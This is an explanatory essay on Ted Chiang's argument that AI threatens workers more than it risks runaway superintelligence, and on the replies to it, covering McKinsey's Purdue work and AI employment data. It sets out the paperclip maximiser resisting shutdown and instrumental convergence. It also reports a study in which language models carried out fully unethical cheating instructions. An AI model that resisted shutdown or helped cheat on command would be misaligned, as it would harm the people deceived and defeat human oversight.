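# Ted Chiang's "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" and the replies to it

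## What does Chiang's essay argue?

In "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?", published in *The New Yorker* in May 2023, the American science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that the main danger of artificial intelligence is economic, because it strengthens company owners against their employees. He compares AI to management consultancies, firms that companies pay for advice on how to run their business, and in particular to McKinsey & Company, the most prestigious of them.

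Chiang studied computer science at college. His novella "Story of Your Life" became the 2016 film *Arrival*, and his fiction has won four Hugo and four Nebula awards, according to the biography in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities. In 2023 Time listed him among the most influential people in AI, describing him as one of the sharpest critics of the technology and the corporations behind it.

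### Midas, the genie and the paperclips

The view Chiang opposes comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, including unintended harm. Many people in the field worry about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. They fear misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. In a system cleverer than its makers, misalignment could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop it.

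Writers on the subject often explain this with a story. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food turns to gold too. A genie who grants wishes literally poses the same problem for anyone who words a wish carelessly. The modern version is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Someone tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine has no malice towards anyone, but the instruction sets no limit, so it converts the planet and everyone on it into paperclips. It also resists being switched off, because that would stop it making paperclips.

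In these genie stories, the person making the wish means no great harm, and the damage happens because the wording doesn't match the intention. Chiang also begins with Midas, but he reads the tale as a warning about greed. On that reading, more careful wording would not have saved the king, because the wish itself was the problem. This shifts attention from the genie to whoever makes the wishes, which for AI is mostly companies.

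### AI as a consultancy

NAB Amplify, a trade site for the broadcasting industry, quoted the passage in which Chiang proposes McKinsey instead of the genie as a metaphor for AI. He wrote that firms like McKinsey helped make mass layoffs a normal way to raise share prices and executives' pay, and that AI could now give managers a cheap substitute for workers. He added that companies already use AI to avoid responsibility by claiming to follow "the algorithm", even though they commissioned it themselves.

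In Chiang's account, a consultancy sells lower labour costs and cover for the decision to cut them. His phrase for it, "capital's willing executioners", comes from the subtitle of *McKinsey & Company* (2019), an essay that a former McKinsey consultant published anonymously in the magazine Current Affairs. The consultant has since identified himself as Garrison Lovely in an interview with Savage (2023), *McKinsey Is Ultraprestigious. It's Also a Blight on the World*. Lovely's essay says that because management pays for the advice, a team looking for savings may examine everything except executive bonuses. To avoid blame, he wrote, consultants put the client's logo on their slides, present their advice as a list of options with the preferred one first, and tell uneasy colleagues that the firm does "execution, not policy". McKinsey survived the collapse of the energy company Enron, although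 it had been as close to Enron's decision-makers as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which did not survive. Part of the explanation, Lovely wrote in The Nation (2023), is that McKinsey keeps its lists of clients and projects secret.

Lovely describes how consultants are protected from blame, whereas Chiang is mostly concerned with how their clients are protected. The two can work together, as when a chief executive who wants to dismiss thousands of people points to the consultants' analysis and the consultants reply that they only advised. Software fits this arrangement imperfectly because a program has no reputation to protect and cannot be held accountable. Its maker and its buyer are left to share any remaining blame.

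The comparison can also persuade only some readers. Lovely himself wrote that people's opinion of McKinsey will largely depend on their opinion of capitalism. Anyone who thinks consultants make companies more productive could take Chiang's metaphor as praise for AI.

Chiang means the comparison to McKinsey to hold whether "AI" is a range of products that help firms cut costs or a semi-autonomous program that solves the problems people give it. He has since defended both cases in interviews. On the first, he told NPR in *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (December 2024, carried by Michigan Public) that companies would adopt generative AI quickly because it lets them spend less. On the second, he asked Julien Crockett in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (2025) to imagine an AI that is better than people at accomplishing tasks and does exactly what its owner tells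 it, and asked whether anyone would want ExxonMobil to have one. The genie stories seem to call for perfect obedience, but that would only make the oil company better at what it already does.

Chiang argues that building an AI that refuses harmful requests would not solve the problem, because most companies would not choose it. According to the essay, as quoted by NAB Amplify, someone will always be able to build AI that puts shareholder value above everything else, and most companies will prefer that product to one with its designer's principles built in. With Crockett, he considered the extreme case of an AI that does what is best for the world even when its users ask for something else, and said he could not see any corporation buying it.

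This argument is about demand, so its strength depends on what the market permits. If regulators required every seller to build in the same refusals, or if courts made buyers pay for the damage, companies could not shop around for something more compliant. Chiang could fairly say this supports him, because both measures change the rules for companies and don't depend on a discovery in computer science. He told Crockett that he dislikes the phrase "the alignment problem", the usual name for making AI pursue the goals people intend. He doubts that it refers to anything beyond the old questions of how to be a good person and how to build a good society. He said that large corporations behave much worse than most of their employees would, and that no equation will fix that. He was also not reassured by the idea of teaching machines values as parents teach children, since ExxonMobil's executives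 presumably also learned as children to treat others as they would like to be treated.

Chiang's catastrophe is one in which corporations use AI to wreck the environment and the working class in pursuit of shareholder value, rather than one in which an AI turns the planet into paperclips. He also applies to capitalism the worry that an AI would resist being switched off, writing that capitalism "will do whatever it takes to prevent us from turning it off". In AI safety terms, he is describing an optimisation process, which is anything that steadily pushes the world toward one measure, such as profit or reproductive fitness. He had already compared companies to a runaway superintelligence in a 2017 BuzzFeed essay, and several of the best-known replies to him address that essay.

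Chiang uses "capitalism" to mean the growing concentration of wealth among ever fewer people, a definition quoted by NAB Amplify. He leaves open whether this concentration is inherent to capitalism or comes only from the way people practise it today. A reader who likes markets and private property could accept that concentration as a target of criticism.

Chiang also expects people to mistake this criticism for hostility to technology and progress. In a passage quoted by Time, he responds by asking what progress means if working people's lives do not improve, and what efficiency is for if the savings all go to shareholders. He defends the Luddites on similar grounds. They were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and their name became an insult for anyone wary of new inventions. Later in 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto",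 which praised economic growth and AI. Chiang called it "mostly nonsense", according to Cosmic Log's *AI-savvy writers do a reality check on techno-optimism*.

It is less clear how firmly Chiang separates the technology from its owners. He told Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities in 2025 that capitalism pushes to turn the whole world into a widget factory and that AI is a powerful tool for doing so, though he also hoped that people might take the tool away and find other uses for it. He admitted to Crockett that he had grown more pessimistic about new technology in general, mainly because he had noticed how often it is used to accumulate wealth.

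### McKinsey and Purdue Pharma

Chiang cites McKinsey's work for Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, as an example of what a consultancy can do. The case over this work was still open when he wrote. The Justice Department settled it in December 2024 and published a detailed account.

McKinsey worked for Purdue on 75 projects between 2004 and 2019. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to marketing OxyContin as less addictive than it was, and McKinsey's partners stayed in close contact with Purdue afterwards. In August 2010 Purdue introduced a version of the pill that was harder to abuse, and sales immediately began to fall. Purdue studied the decline and attributed it largely to fewer prescriptions for people who were abusing the drug. In May 2013 it hired McKinsey to find ways to raise revenue soon. The consultants advised Purdue on how to "turbocharge" sales,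 partly by aiming more marketing at the doctors who prescribed most, including some whose opioid prescriptions were unsafe, ineffective and medically unnecessary. They also rode along with Purdue's sales representatives, and one consultant wrote that a pharmacist had a gun and was shaking, and that abuse was "definitely a huge issue". That August McKinsey's partners presented the plan to members of Purdue's board, who endorsed it. McKinsey estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars were at stake.

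The Purdue case suits Chiang's purpose better than any story about a genie who misunderstands a wish, because McKinsey understood the request. Purdue wanted more revenue, and McKinsey's plan slowed the fall in sales but harmed public health. If a capable AI had given the same advice, an engineer checking whether it had done what its user intended would have found nothing wrong.

The settlement is awkward for Chiang's argument about blame. McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million. About half settled civil claims that its advice had led government health programmes to pay for unnecessary prescriptions, and the rest included more than $93 million, which was everything Purdue had paid the firm. The total is roughly seven times McKinsey's fees from Purdue. The firm also entered a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but don't pursue them as long as the company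 meets set conditions. It may not help market controlled substances during that time. The Justice Department said this was the first time a management consultancy had faced criminal responsibility for advice that led a client to commit a crime. McKinsey (2024) apologised and said it accepted responsibility.

So a consultancy can lose its protection, but in this case it took more than eleven years from the 2013 project. The advice led only to a misdemeanour charge of conspiring to misbrand a drug, while the felony charge was for destroying records. Martin Elling, the former senior partner who had directed about 30 of the Purdue projects, was also sentenced for destroying records. He deleted Purdue files from his laptop in 2018 after emailing himself reminders to do it, and in May 2025 a federal court gave him six months in prison, the Justice Department reported in *Former Senior Partner at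 McKinsey & Company Sentenced*. This supports a weaker version of Chiang's claim about cover, that hiring an adviser delays blame and makes it less clear who is responsible.

### A prediction, a dismissal and a remedy

Chiang's essay combines three claims that need separate evidence. He predicts that AI will enrich owners at workers' expense. He dismisses the idea that machines with goals of their own are a serious danger. As a remedy, he proposes changing the economic rules, not only the software.

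Economists would look for the predicted effect in the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers. A stronger version of the prediction is that AI will concentrate power, giving a small group lasting control over wealth or government. The 2023 profile in Time covered both versions, paraphrasing Chiang as arguing that AI threatens to widen inequality, weaken workers and entrench an oligarchy of technology companies unless the structure of the economy changes. According to NAB Amplify, he called the economy a "treadmill of our own making" in an interview with Vanity Fair at about the same time. He said people could probably get off it but would first have to agree that they wanted to, and that for now they were only building tools that reinforce it.

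Chiang's prediction had shifted somewhat by his NPR interview in December 2024. He said that generative AI was not fundamentally a transformative tool and that companies would discover too late how poorly it worked. By then they might have made a lot of money in the short term while destroying whole industries and thousands or millions of jobs. This differs from a forecast in which AI does the work well and the owners keep the savings, which should raise the capital share and keep it up. If the tools disappoint, workers lose their jobs and the owners' gains may not last either.

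None of the three claims depends on the others. Owners could grow richer from AI, and people could still lose control of it later. Profiting from today's systems gives a company very little evidence about whether it could correct a far more capable one, and the pressure to cut costs that Chiang describes might well lead it to spend less on supervision. Even if no machine ever acquires a goal of its own, owners might fail to gain at workers' expense, for instance if competition among AI suppliers pushed prices down and the savings reached the public. Someone who thinks wealth is already too concentrated has a reason to adopt the remedy and change the rules even if AI is a minor invention. Someone else might accept the whole prediction but reject the remedy because they expect redistribution to cost more in lost growth than workers would get back.

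The ExxonMobil example supports Chiang's remedy but not his dismissal. It stipulates an AI that does exactly what its owner says, which many AI safety researchers doubt anyone can build, so it shows at most that obedience would not be enough. Chiang bases the dismissal on other grounds. He told Time that a computer able to make itself smarter was "a really interesting story idea" and that it was jarring to hear people discuss it as a real prospect. In 2021 he had argued in *The New Yorker* that such an "intelligence explosion" looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions, as the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* recounts. And in January 2025 he told Crockett that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not reason and that extra data and computing power were bringing diminishing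 returns. These are claims about what machines can do, so a more capable machine could refute them without refuting anything he says about who owns it.

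## Does the likeness between corporations and a feared AI show that the fear is misplaced?

In his 2017 BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang compared companies with runaway machines to explain why technology executives were so afraid of AI.

### Strawberry fields

Elon Musk had told Vanity Fair that year about an imaginary AI whose job is to pick strawberries. It keeps redesigning itself to pick more of them, and ends up destroying civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that this sounds absurd to most people, but that a surprising number of technologists believe it because they already know organisations that behave this way. He wrote that every start-up wishes it could grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it had a monopoly.

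Chiang argued that the strawberry-picking AI lacks insight, by which he meant the ability to recognise one's own condition. Most adults have at some point asked whether what they were doing was a good idea, but the AI never does. According to passages quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, he thought corporations don't either. The people in charge are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism leads them to replace their own judgement of what is good with "whatever the market decides". Chiang concluded that billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", expecting a superintelligence to stop at nothing because that was their own attitude in business.

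Chiang was more worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligent AI. He found it ironic that people hoped to teach ethics to machines after failing to teach any to corporations, and he suspected that friendly AI was more fun to think about than industry regulation.

Chiang made a broader claim in a 2021 podcast interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, saying that most fears about AI, and about technology in general, "are best understood as fears about capitalism". The blog kottke.org reproduced the passage in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*. Chiang thought people would worry much less about a new technology in a world run on Scandinavian lines, with universal health care, child care for everyone and maybe a basic income. Not all technology would be benign, but people could weigh its merits and drawbacks without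 also fearing what companies would do with it.

This thought experiment helps separate fears about capitalism, which fade in the imaginary Denmark, from fears about the technology itself. Fear of unemployment mostly fades, but fear of losing control of a superintelligence does not, because benefits such as free child care would not help anyone control it. According to the University of Notre Dame, Klein had asked whether we should fear a superintelligent AI that copies itself. Chiang's examples were about jobs and costs, so they don't answer that question, although he left room for exceptions by saying "most".

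### Stars and fusion plants

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to the BuzzFeed essay in January 2018 on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that corporations resemble the feared AI, and said some likeness is to be expected because a superintelligence would be an optimisation process, as evolution, capitalism and politics are. Evolution pushes relentlessly for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability. Such a process can contain knowledge of what people value without acting on it. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander expected a superintelligence to be in a similar position.

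He then objected to treating the likeness as evidence that the fear is absurd. When astronomers were unsure whether black holes existed, nobody thought it relevant that the Pentagon's budget was "the real black hole". He thought Chiang's inference was worse, because companies and the feared AI share a mechanism. He compared it to noticing that a fusion power plant would closely resemble a star, declaring that stars are the real fusion plants, and concluding that no one will ever build a fusion plant.

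Alexander's example can be taken further. Stars show that fusion happens, which is a reason to think fusion power is possible. Similarly, if large corporations behave worse than most of their employees would, as Chiang says they do, then a system can pursue a goal its own members would reject, which makes misalignment more plausible.

Alexander also distrusted the diagnosis of projection, the habit of seeing one's own faults in others. In his practice, he is reluctant to make it unless he knows a patient very well. He described amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she unconsciously hates them, and are then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing the children. To show that anyone can find a resemblance between a person and what that person fears or studies, he argued that Einstein, a superstar who drew money away from the humanities,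 had naturally imagined stars that suck in everything around them.

His last objection was that the worry about superintelligence started outside Silicon Valley, with Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. Leading AI scientists then brought it to public attention, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. He compared singling out the billionaires to dismissing global warming because Hollywood celebrities talk about it and Hollywood has a harassment problem.

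Chiang could accept most of this history. Even if Bostrom published the idea first, projection might still explain why it appealed to Musk. The academics may not have been first, since one commenter on Alexander's post pointed out that *The Terminator*, a film about murderous machines, came out when Bostrom was a child. But if Musk and Gates are projecting, that is only a reason to give their beliefs less weight. It would not affect anyone who was persuaded by Bostrom's arguments and didn't care what billionaires thought.

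The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who admires Chiang's fiction, saw mostly the same errors and praised Alexander's account of them. In *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018) he summarised the essay as arguing that only capitalism poses a real danger, because capitalism exists and superintelligent AI does not. He called this a non sequitur. Whether a danger exists yet is relevant to what people should deal with first, but it has little bearing on how bad the danger would be once it arrived.

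The economist Joshua Gans had responded the day after the essay appeared, in *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* on Digitopoly. He could not tell whether Chiang thought AI was a problem. If technologists fear AI only because they overestimate what corporations can do, Gans argued, Chiang should next have shown that corporate power is less real than they think. Chiang instead spent the rest of the essay arguing that this power is real and unchecked, which makes the technologists' fear look better founded.

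Gans also thought Chiang had the economics wrong. Google and Facebook do meet the traditional criteria for a monopoly in their main markets, he wrote, but the resulting antitrust scrutiny restrains them. Chiang had taken the lack of a paid, ad-free Facebook as proof that the company cares only about showing ads. Gans thought users would not pay more than the ads earn, and that Facebook had found a balance. This does little to weaken Chiang's argument, because a company that picks whichever version earns more is still maximising revenue.

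### Was Chiang denying the danger?

Some of Alexander's commenters thought he had misread the essay. One, komponisto, said that it was about capitalism and used the billionaires' fear of AI only to describe what was wrong with capitalism. On that reading, the essay cannot be an argument that AI is safe, because the comparison works only if the feared AI is dangerous. Another, danielsodash, described Chiang's view of AI as neutral or perhaps complacent, and suggested worrying about both AI and capitalism. Garrison Lovely, the former McKinsey consultant, has since made a similar argument.

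This defence fits the essay's structure better than its wording. Other commenters quoted Chiang's remark that the fears are probably genuine but "that doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". He had also written that people were still a long way from a robot that could walk into a kitchen and scramble some eggs. A commenter called Mellow Irony pointed out that this attitude weakens Chiang's own case, because if worrying about runaway AI is frivolous and capitalism is like runaway AI, then worrying about capitalism starts to look frivolous too.

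Sniffnoy, who shared Alexander's concern about AI, objected that Alexander had not answered Chiang's claims about AI itself. Alexander replied that he would if Chiang ever made such an argument, and linked to an FAQ he had written about superintelligence. Another reader, Not A Random Name, found the post no more convincing than being told to trust Alexander or do the research, and added that a bad argument can still have a true conclusion.

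Sniffnoy found one direct argument in the essay. Chiang says that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it might just as easily be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems nobody can understand. A commenter replied that even the mathematician could be dangerous, since it might use the atoms in people's bodies to build itself a bigger brain. AI safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. This is a direct reason to expect danger, but Alexander mostly left it to his link rather than explaining it in his post.

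The commenters also disagreed about how far the likeness goes. One said that capitalism has a limit the paperclip maximiser lacks, because the price of paperclips falls once people have enough of them and the factory stops. Another answered that this limits only the making of paperclips, while the company wants profit and never has enough of it. A third said that other companies limit its profit. John Schilling added that people acting together, usually through the courts or the state, can and do defeat corporations, whereas the feared AI is supposed to be invincible against any combination of humans. This difference makes the AI more frightening than the corporation, since courts and competitors can restrain a company only because it is not much cleverer than they are.

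The comparison is a fair criticism of people who dread a single-minded machine but are relaxed about single-minded companies. Anyone who takes Musk's strawberry story seriously has reason to ask what keeps Tesla in check. But the comparison fails as an argument that AI is safe, and calling the fear a projection doesn't strengthen that argument. The likeness to corporations also doesn't support Chiang's doubts about whether anyone will build a superintelligence and what it would be like.

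### Corporations as slow AI

The British science fiction writer Charles Stross made almost the same comparison that month and used it to predict what AI would do. Stross (2017) told the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig, that artificial intelligence arrived sometime between 1553 and 1844, as "very old, very slow AIs" called corporations. He said afterwards that he had been writing about the idea since 2010 and had come across Chiang's essay halfway through writing the talk.

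Stross applied instrumental convergence to companies. Whatever a company sells, it has to bring in revenue or it will go bust or be bought by a rival, so all companies share that goal. He compared the car industry, together with oil, road building and insurance, to a paperclip maximiser that kills about 1.25 million people a year in accidents as a side effect of selling cars. Regulation has made cars much safer, with seat belts and crumple zones, but Stross argued that industries can capture their regulators, partly because the people who understand a complex technology mostly work in it. Regulators can also be too slow. When Europe began requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies in 2011, companies already had other ways of tracking people.

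From this he expected trouble with faster systems, and he gave four examples:

- propaganda aimed at individual voters
- convincing fake video and audio
- apps that use machine learning to make themselves more addictive
- apps that find members of a hated group nearby and reward users for attacking them

He thought that by 2027 nobody would be able to trust a video without a cryptographic signature showing which device had recorded it.

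The evidence for these forecasts was uneven. For the first, Stross relied on the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and when a reader asked whether the firm had lived up to its publicity, he answered that it hardly mattered because the real thing would arrive soon. The general reasoning is sounder. If the law lags behind companies, it will lag further behind software that changes faster. This reasoning makes the likeness a reason to worry about new AI, which is the opposite of how Chiang uses it.

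Stross shared some of Chiang's scorn. He called Musk's alarm about AI "mirror-blind", and Boing Boing (2017) grouped him with Chiang, reporting that Stross thought technology billionaires were projecting fears of their own businesses onto computers. He also doubted that self-directed, human-like AI would arrive soon, partly because he saw little evidence of such machines and thought almost nobody wanted them. These reasons are separate from his account of companies and regulators, so a reader can reject them and still accept that account.

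### AI as a social technology

Others have since extended the comparison beyond companies. The economist Brad DeLong's *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), for instance, applies the phrase "slow-AI" to markets, bureaucracies and democracies. Chiang and Stross liken companies to the AI people fear. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, reverses the comparison and likens actual AI to markets and bureaucracies.

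Farrell and Shalizi argue that it is a "category error" to see large language models as self-motivated agents in the making. They regard the models as social technologies, meaning systematic ways of reorganising relationships among people. A chatbot connects its user with the people who wrote the text it learned from, though the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi find stories about paperclip maximisers "not nearly weird enough" compared with what is already happening.

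They argue that AI, like older institutions, simplifies. They borrow the term "coarse-graining" from complexity science for a simplified picture of something too complicated to grasp whole. Prices and census categories are examples, and so is a language model, which simplifies an enormous body of text. Every simplification discards information, and this can help some people while harming others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to lift it into a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked technical. Chiang's complaint about managers who hide behind "the algorithm" is similar, and it doesn't depend on a machine having a will of its own.

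But Farrell and Shalizi do not expect AI to make its owners all-powerful either. They write that it is "not the apotheosis of the robot gods nor yet of their human masters". Much of their paper, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, is about government. They argue that officials have to balance aims that can't be measured on the same scale, so no design is best at everything, and adding AI to a bureaucracy will solve some problems and create others. In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell says the paper also blames speculation about human-level AI for helping to inspire DOGE, Musk's project to shrink the US federal administration.

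Alexander's objection to Chiang does not apply to this argument, because Farrell and Shalizi are making a claim about what language models are. Their claim is still too weak to remove the fear. They describe the models as "no more than coarse-grainings" of text, further processed to seem natural and carry out complex tasks. A safety researcher would look for trouble in that further processing, since a model trained to complete tasks could summarise human culture and also push steadily toward a goal. A system can also be dangerous without motives of its own. The paperclip maximiser, for example, has no malice or resentment. In a 2010 essay that Farrell quotes in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Shalizi wrote that markets and bureaucracies have an "implacable drive" to expand, choosing "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" sounded too human.

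Farrell and Shalizi credit the "category error" argument to earlier work with Alison Gopnik and James Evans. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), which the four wrote together, calls the discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived", but also says, more mildly, that people should not view the models "primarily as intelligent agents". The milder wording is easier to defend because it allows a model to be a social technology and still pursue goals, as a company does.

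## Does AI enrich owners and shield them from blame?

In May 2023, the month the McKinsey essay appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz replied to its argument about owners, workers and blame. Mowshowitz writes a weekly newsletter on AI and fears that advanced systems could kill everyone. Scott Alexander, Olle Häggström and Joshua Gans had replied to Chiang's earlier BuzzFeed essay.

Mowshowitz agreed with Chiang that the story of King Midas is about greed, but thought it was also about careless wording. Chiang offered the selfish wish as an alternative to the badly worded one. Mowshowitz thought the two belong together because greed is a leading reason people fail to think things through. Anyone worried about greedy humans, he wrote, should worry about greedy humans telling their AIs to be as greedy as possible. On his reading, a company in a hurry to make money is also the company most likely to give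 a powerful system a badly chosen goal.

He was less sympathetic to the essay's economics. He read the essay as mainly a case for more redistribution with or without AI, and for even more if AI increases inequality. He also called it "very non-obvious" that AI will increase inequality. He didn't explain why, but AI could plausibly reduce it in some ways. Cheap legal advice is worth most to people who can't afford a lawyer, for example, and a tool that helps beginners more than experts would narrow the pay gap between them. Whether such effects outweigh the money that companies save on labour is an empirical question.

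### Is software a good scapegoat?

Chiang thinks AI helps managers avoid responsibility. Mowshowitz argues that in important ways it does the opposite. A manager can act on a hunch and never explain it, but a program follows a procedure that others can examine and criticise. He compares human decisions to non-fiction, which doesn't have to make sense, and AI decisions to fiction, which does. A firm that hands a decision to software therefore gives up some freedom to act as it likes.

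He conceded that managers can say "the algorithm said so", but pointed out that they can say the same of basic arithmetic or a rule of thumb. He thought firms often choose a deliberately crude rule because it protects them from blame. His own complaints about McKinsey were that it milks its clients, makes them look and feel responsible, serves as a weapon in office politics and absorbs talented people who could be doing something better. None of these worried him about AI. He may have dismissed the second complaint too quickly, since making a client look responsible is much of what Chiang means by cover.

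Mowshowitz's argument is strongest where outsiders can test the software. If a bank uses a program to approve loans, an investigator can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's postcode, and compare the answers, which nobody can do with a loan officer. But the bank controls the program and has little reason to let critics test it, so the extra scrutiny depends on a regulator or court with the power to demand access.

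Experiments have since tested the related question of whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct machines to carry out tasks in which cheating paid. Some people could influence the machine without telling it what to do, either by supervised learning, in which a program copies the pattern in a set of examples, or by giving it a high-level goal. Köbis and colleagues found that requests for cheating increased under both methods, whether people chose to delegate or had to.

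This is close to the behaviour Chiang describes. A manager who asks a system to raise profits never has to write down an instruction to deceive anyone. This also limits Mowshowitz's argument, because an investigator who read the instruction would find only an ordinary business goal. The investigator would have to look at what the system did and ask whether the manager should have expected it.

The researchers also had people give written instructions to large language models and to human agents. People did not always ask the models for more cheating than they asked of other people. The larger difference was that the models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it, and a company that wanted to cheat would have no reason to write them. In an ordinary company,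 some dishonest plans fail because an employee refuses, so replacing that employee with a compliant model removes an obstacle to cheating.

The experiments measured dishonesty rather than blame, so they cannot show whether customers, judges or voters forgive an executive more readily when a machine did the work. That is the part of Chiang's claim that most needs evidence. People doing small paid tasks may also behave differently from managers with careers and legal departments. The subject still matters in practice. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* points out that AI already screens job candidates and recommends whom to hire and fire.

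### An example with invented numbers

Whether AI enriches owners "at workers' expense" depends on the comparison. Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60% going to workers and the rest to owners. AI then raises output to 120, while the workers' share falls to 50%. The last row of the table shows the result if workers had kept their 60% share.

| | Output | Workers' share | Workers receive | Owners receive |
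|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| After AI | 120 | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| After AI, with the old share | 120 | 60% | 72 | 48 |

The capital share has risen from 40% to 50%, and the owners' income has grown by half. Workers' total income is unchanged, so inequality between the two groups has increased. If each worker's pay is also unchanged, no worker is poorer. Workers as a group lose income only if their share falls below 50%. More generally, if output grows by a fraction *g*, they lose income only if their share falls below its old value divided by 1 + *g*.

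The example supports Chiang's complaint about progress, because all 20 units of new output have gone to owners and working people's lives have not improved. Workers have 12 units less than they would if they had kept their old share. But the example does not support his more drastic picture of AI wrecking the working class. For that, workers would have to lose income, security or something else they already had. Evidence of a rising capital share would therefore confirm only the complaint about progress.

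It also shows why Mowshowitz could separate redistribution from AI. If a government taxed owners 12 and gave the money to workers, workers would have 72 and owners 48, both more than before. Even if the tax discouraged investment and output reached only 110, both groups could still come out ahead. Growth makes redistribution easier because owners can give up part of their gain and still be richer than they were.

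Mowshowitz shared one of Chiang's worries, that AI would sharpen competition and use up the slack in people's lives. Firms now have selfish reasons to treat staff decently, because they need to keep up morale, attract good people and maintain a healthy culture. AI could weaken those reasons, since a company that can replace a department with software has less to fear from its discontent. In the example, that loss of bargaining power could push the workers' share below 50%, the threshold under which they become poorer.

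One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter argued that people would still find paid work for a while. Former office workers might become janitors in the buildings that house the AI, and cheap AI services could give them a high standard of living. In the long run, though, the reader expected AI companies to bid up the price of natural resources until it cost less to build and maintain a robot janitor than to feed a human one.

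People might not earn enough to live on, despite the usual reassurance that they will always be relatively better at something. That comparative advantage, as economists call it, guarantees them only some wage. If a robot can clean a building for 10 a day and a person needs 15 a day for food and shelter, no employer will pay the person enough. Anyone without property would then depend on charity or the state. The reader was describing what would follow if AI became ubiquitous and everyone still respected property rights, without endorsing that assumption. Ownership decides who prospers in this scenario, as Chiang concludes, but it requires machines far more capable than he expects.

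### Fewer jobs for beginners

The workers' 60 in the example is a total, which can stay the same while some people lose out. If ten workers earn 6 each and the firm doesn't replace one who retires, the other nine could share the same 60 and earn about 6.7 each, while the young person who would have taken the tenth job gets none of it. Much of the employment evidence from 2026 fits that pattern.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most detailed study, uses records from the US payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment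 in the exposed occupations therefore fell by 19% relative to the rest, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Employment at these firms grew by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The authors found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap among young workers comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs, and it has not appeared in base pay.

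This differs from the mass layoffs in Chiang's comparison with McKinsey. A manager who dismisses a thousand people may want a consultant or an algorithm to blame, but one who leaves vacancies unfilled hardly needs an excuse, because the people affected never worked there. The losses also divide workers. Employment fell where people mostly use AI to do a task in their place, but was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff, where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

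Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they first reported the gap in 2025, economists at Google attributed it to interest rates (Fortune, 2026). The newer data weaken that explanation, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it remains when technology firms and computing jobs are left out. Other doubts are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, some of the trends began to diverge before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. The data also cover only firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 onwards, so they miss companies that closed and new ones that AI may have helped to start.

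Hiring has changed similarly in France. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed group, which includes translators, journalists and word-processing operators. Departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in exposed occupations and 6% in the others.

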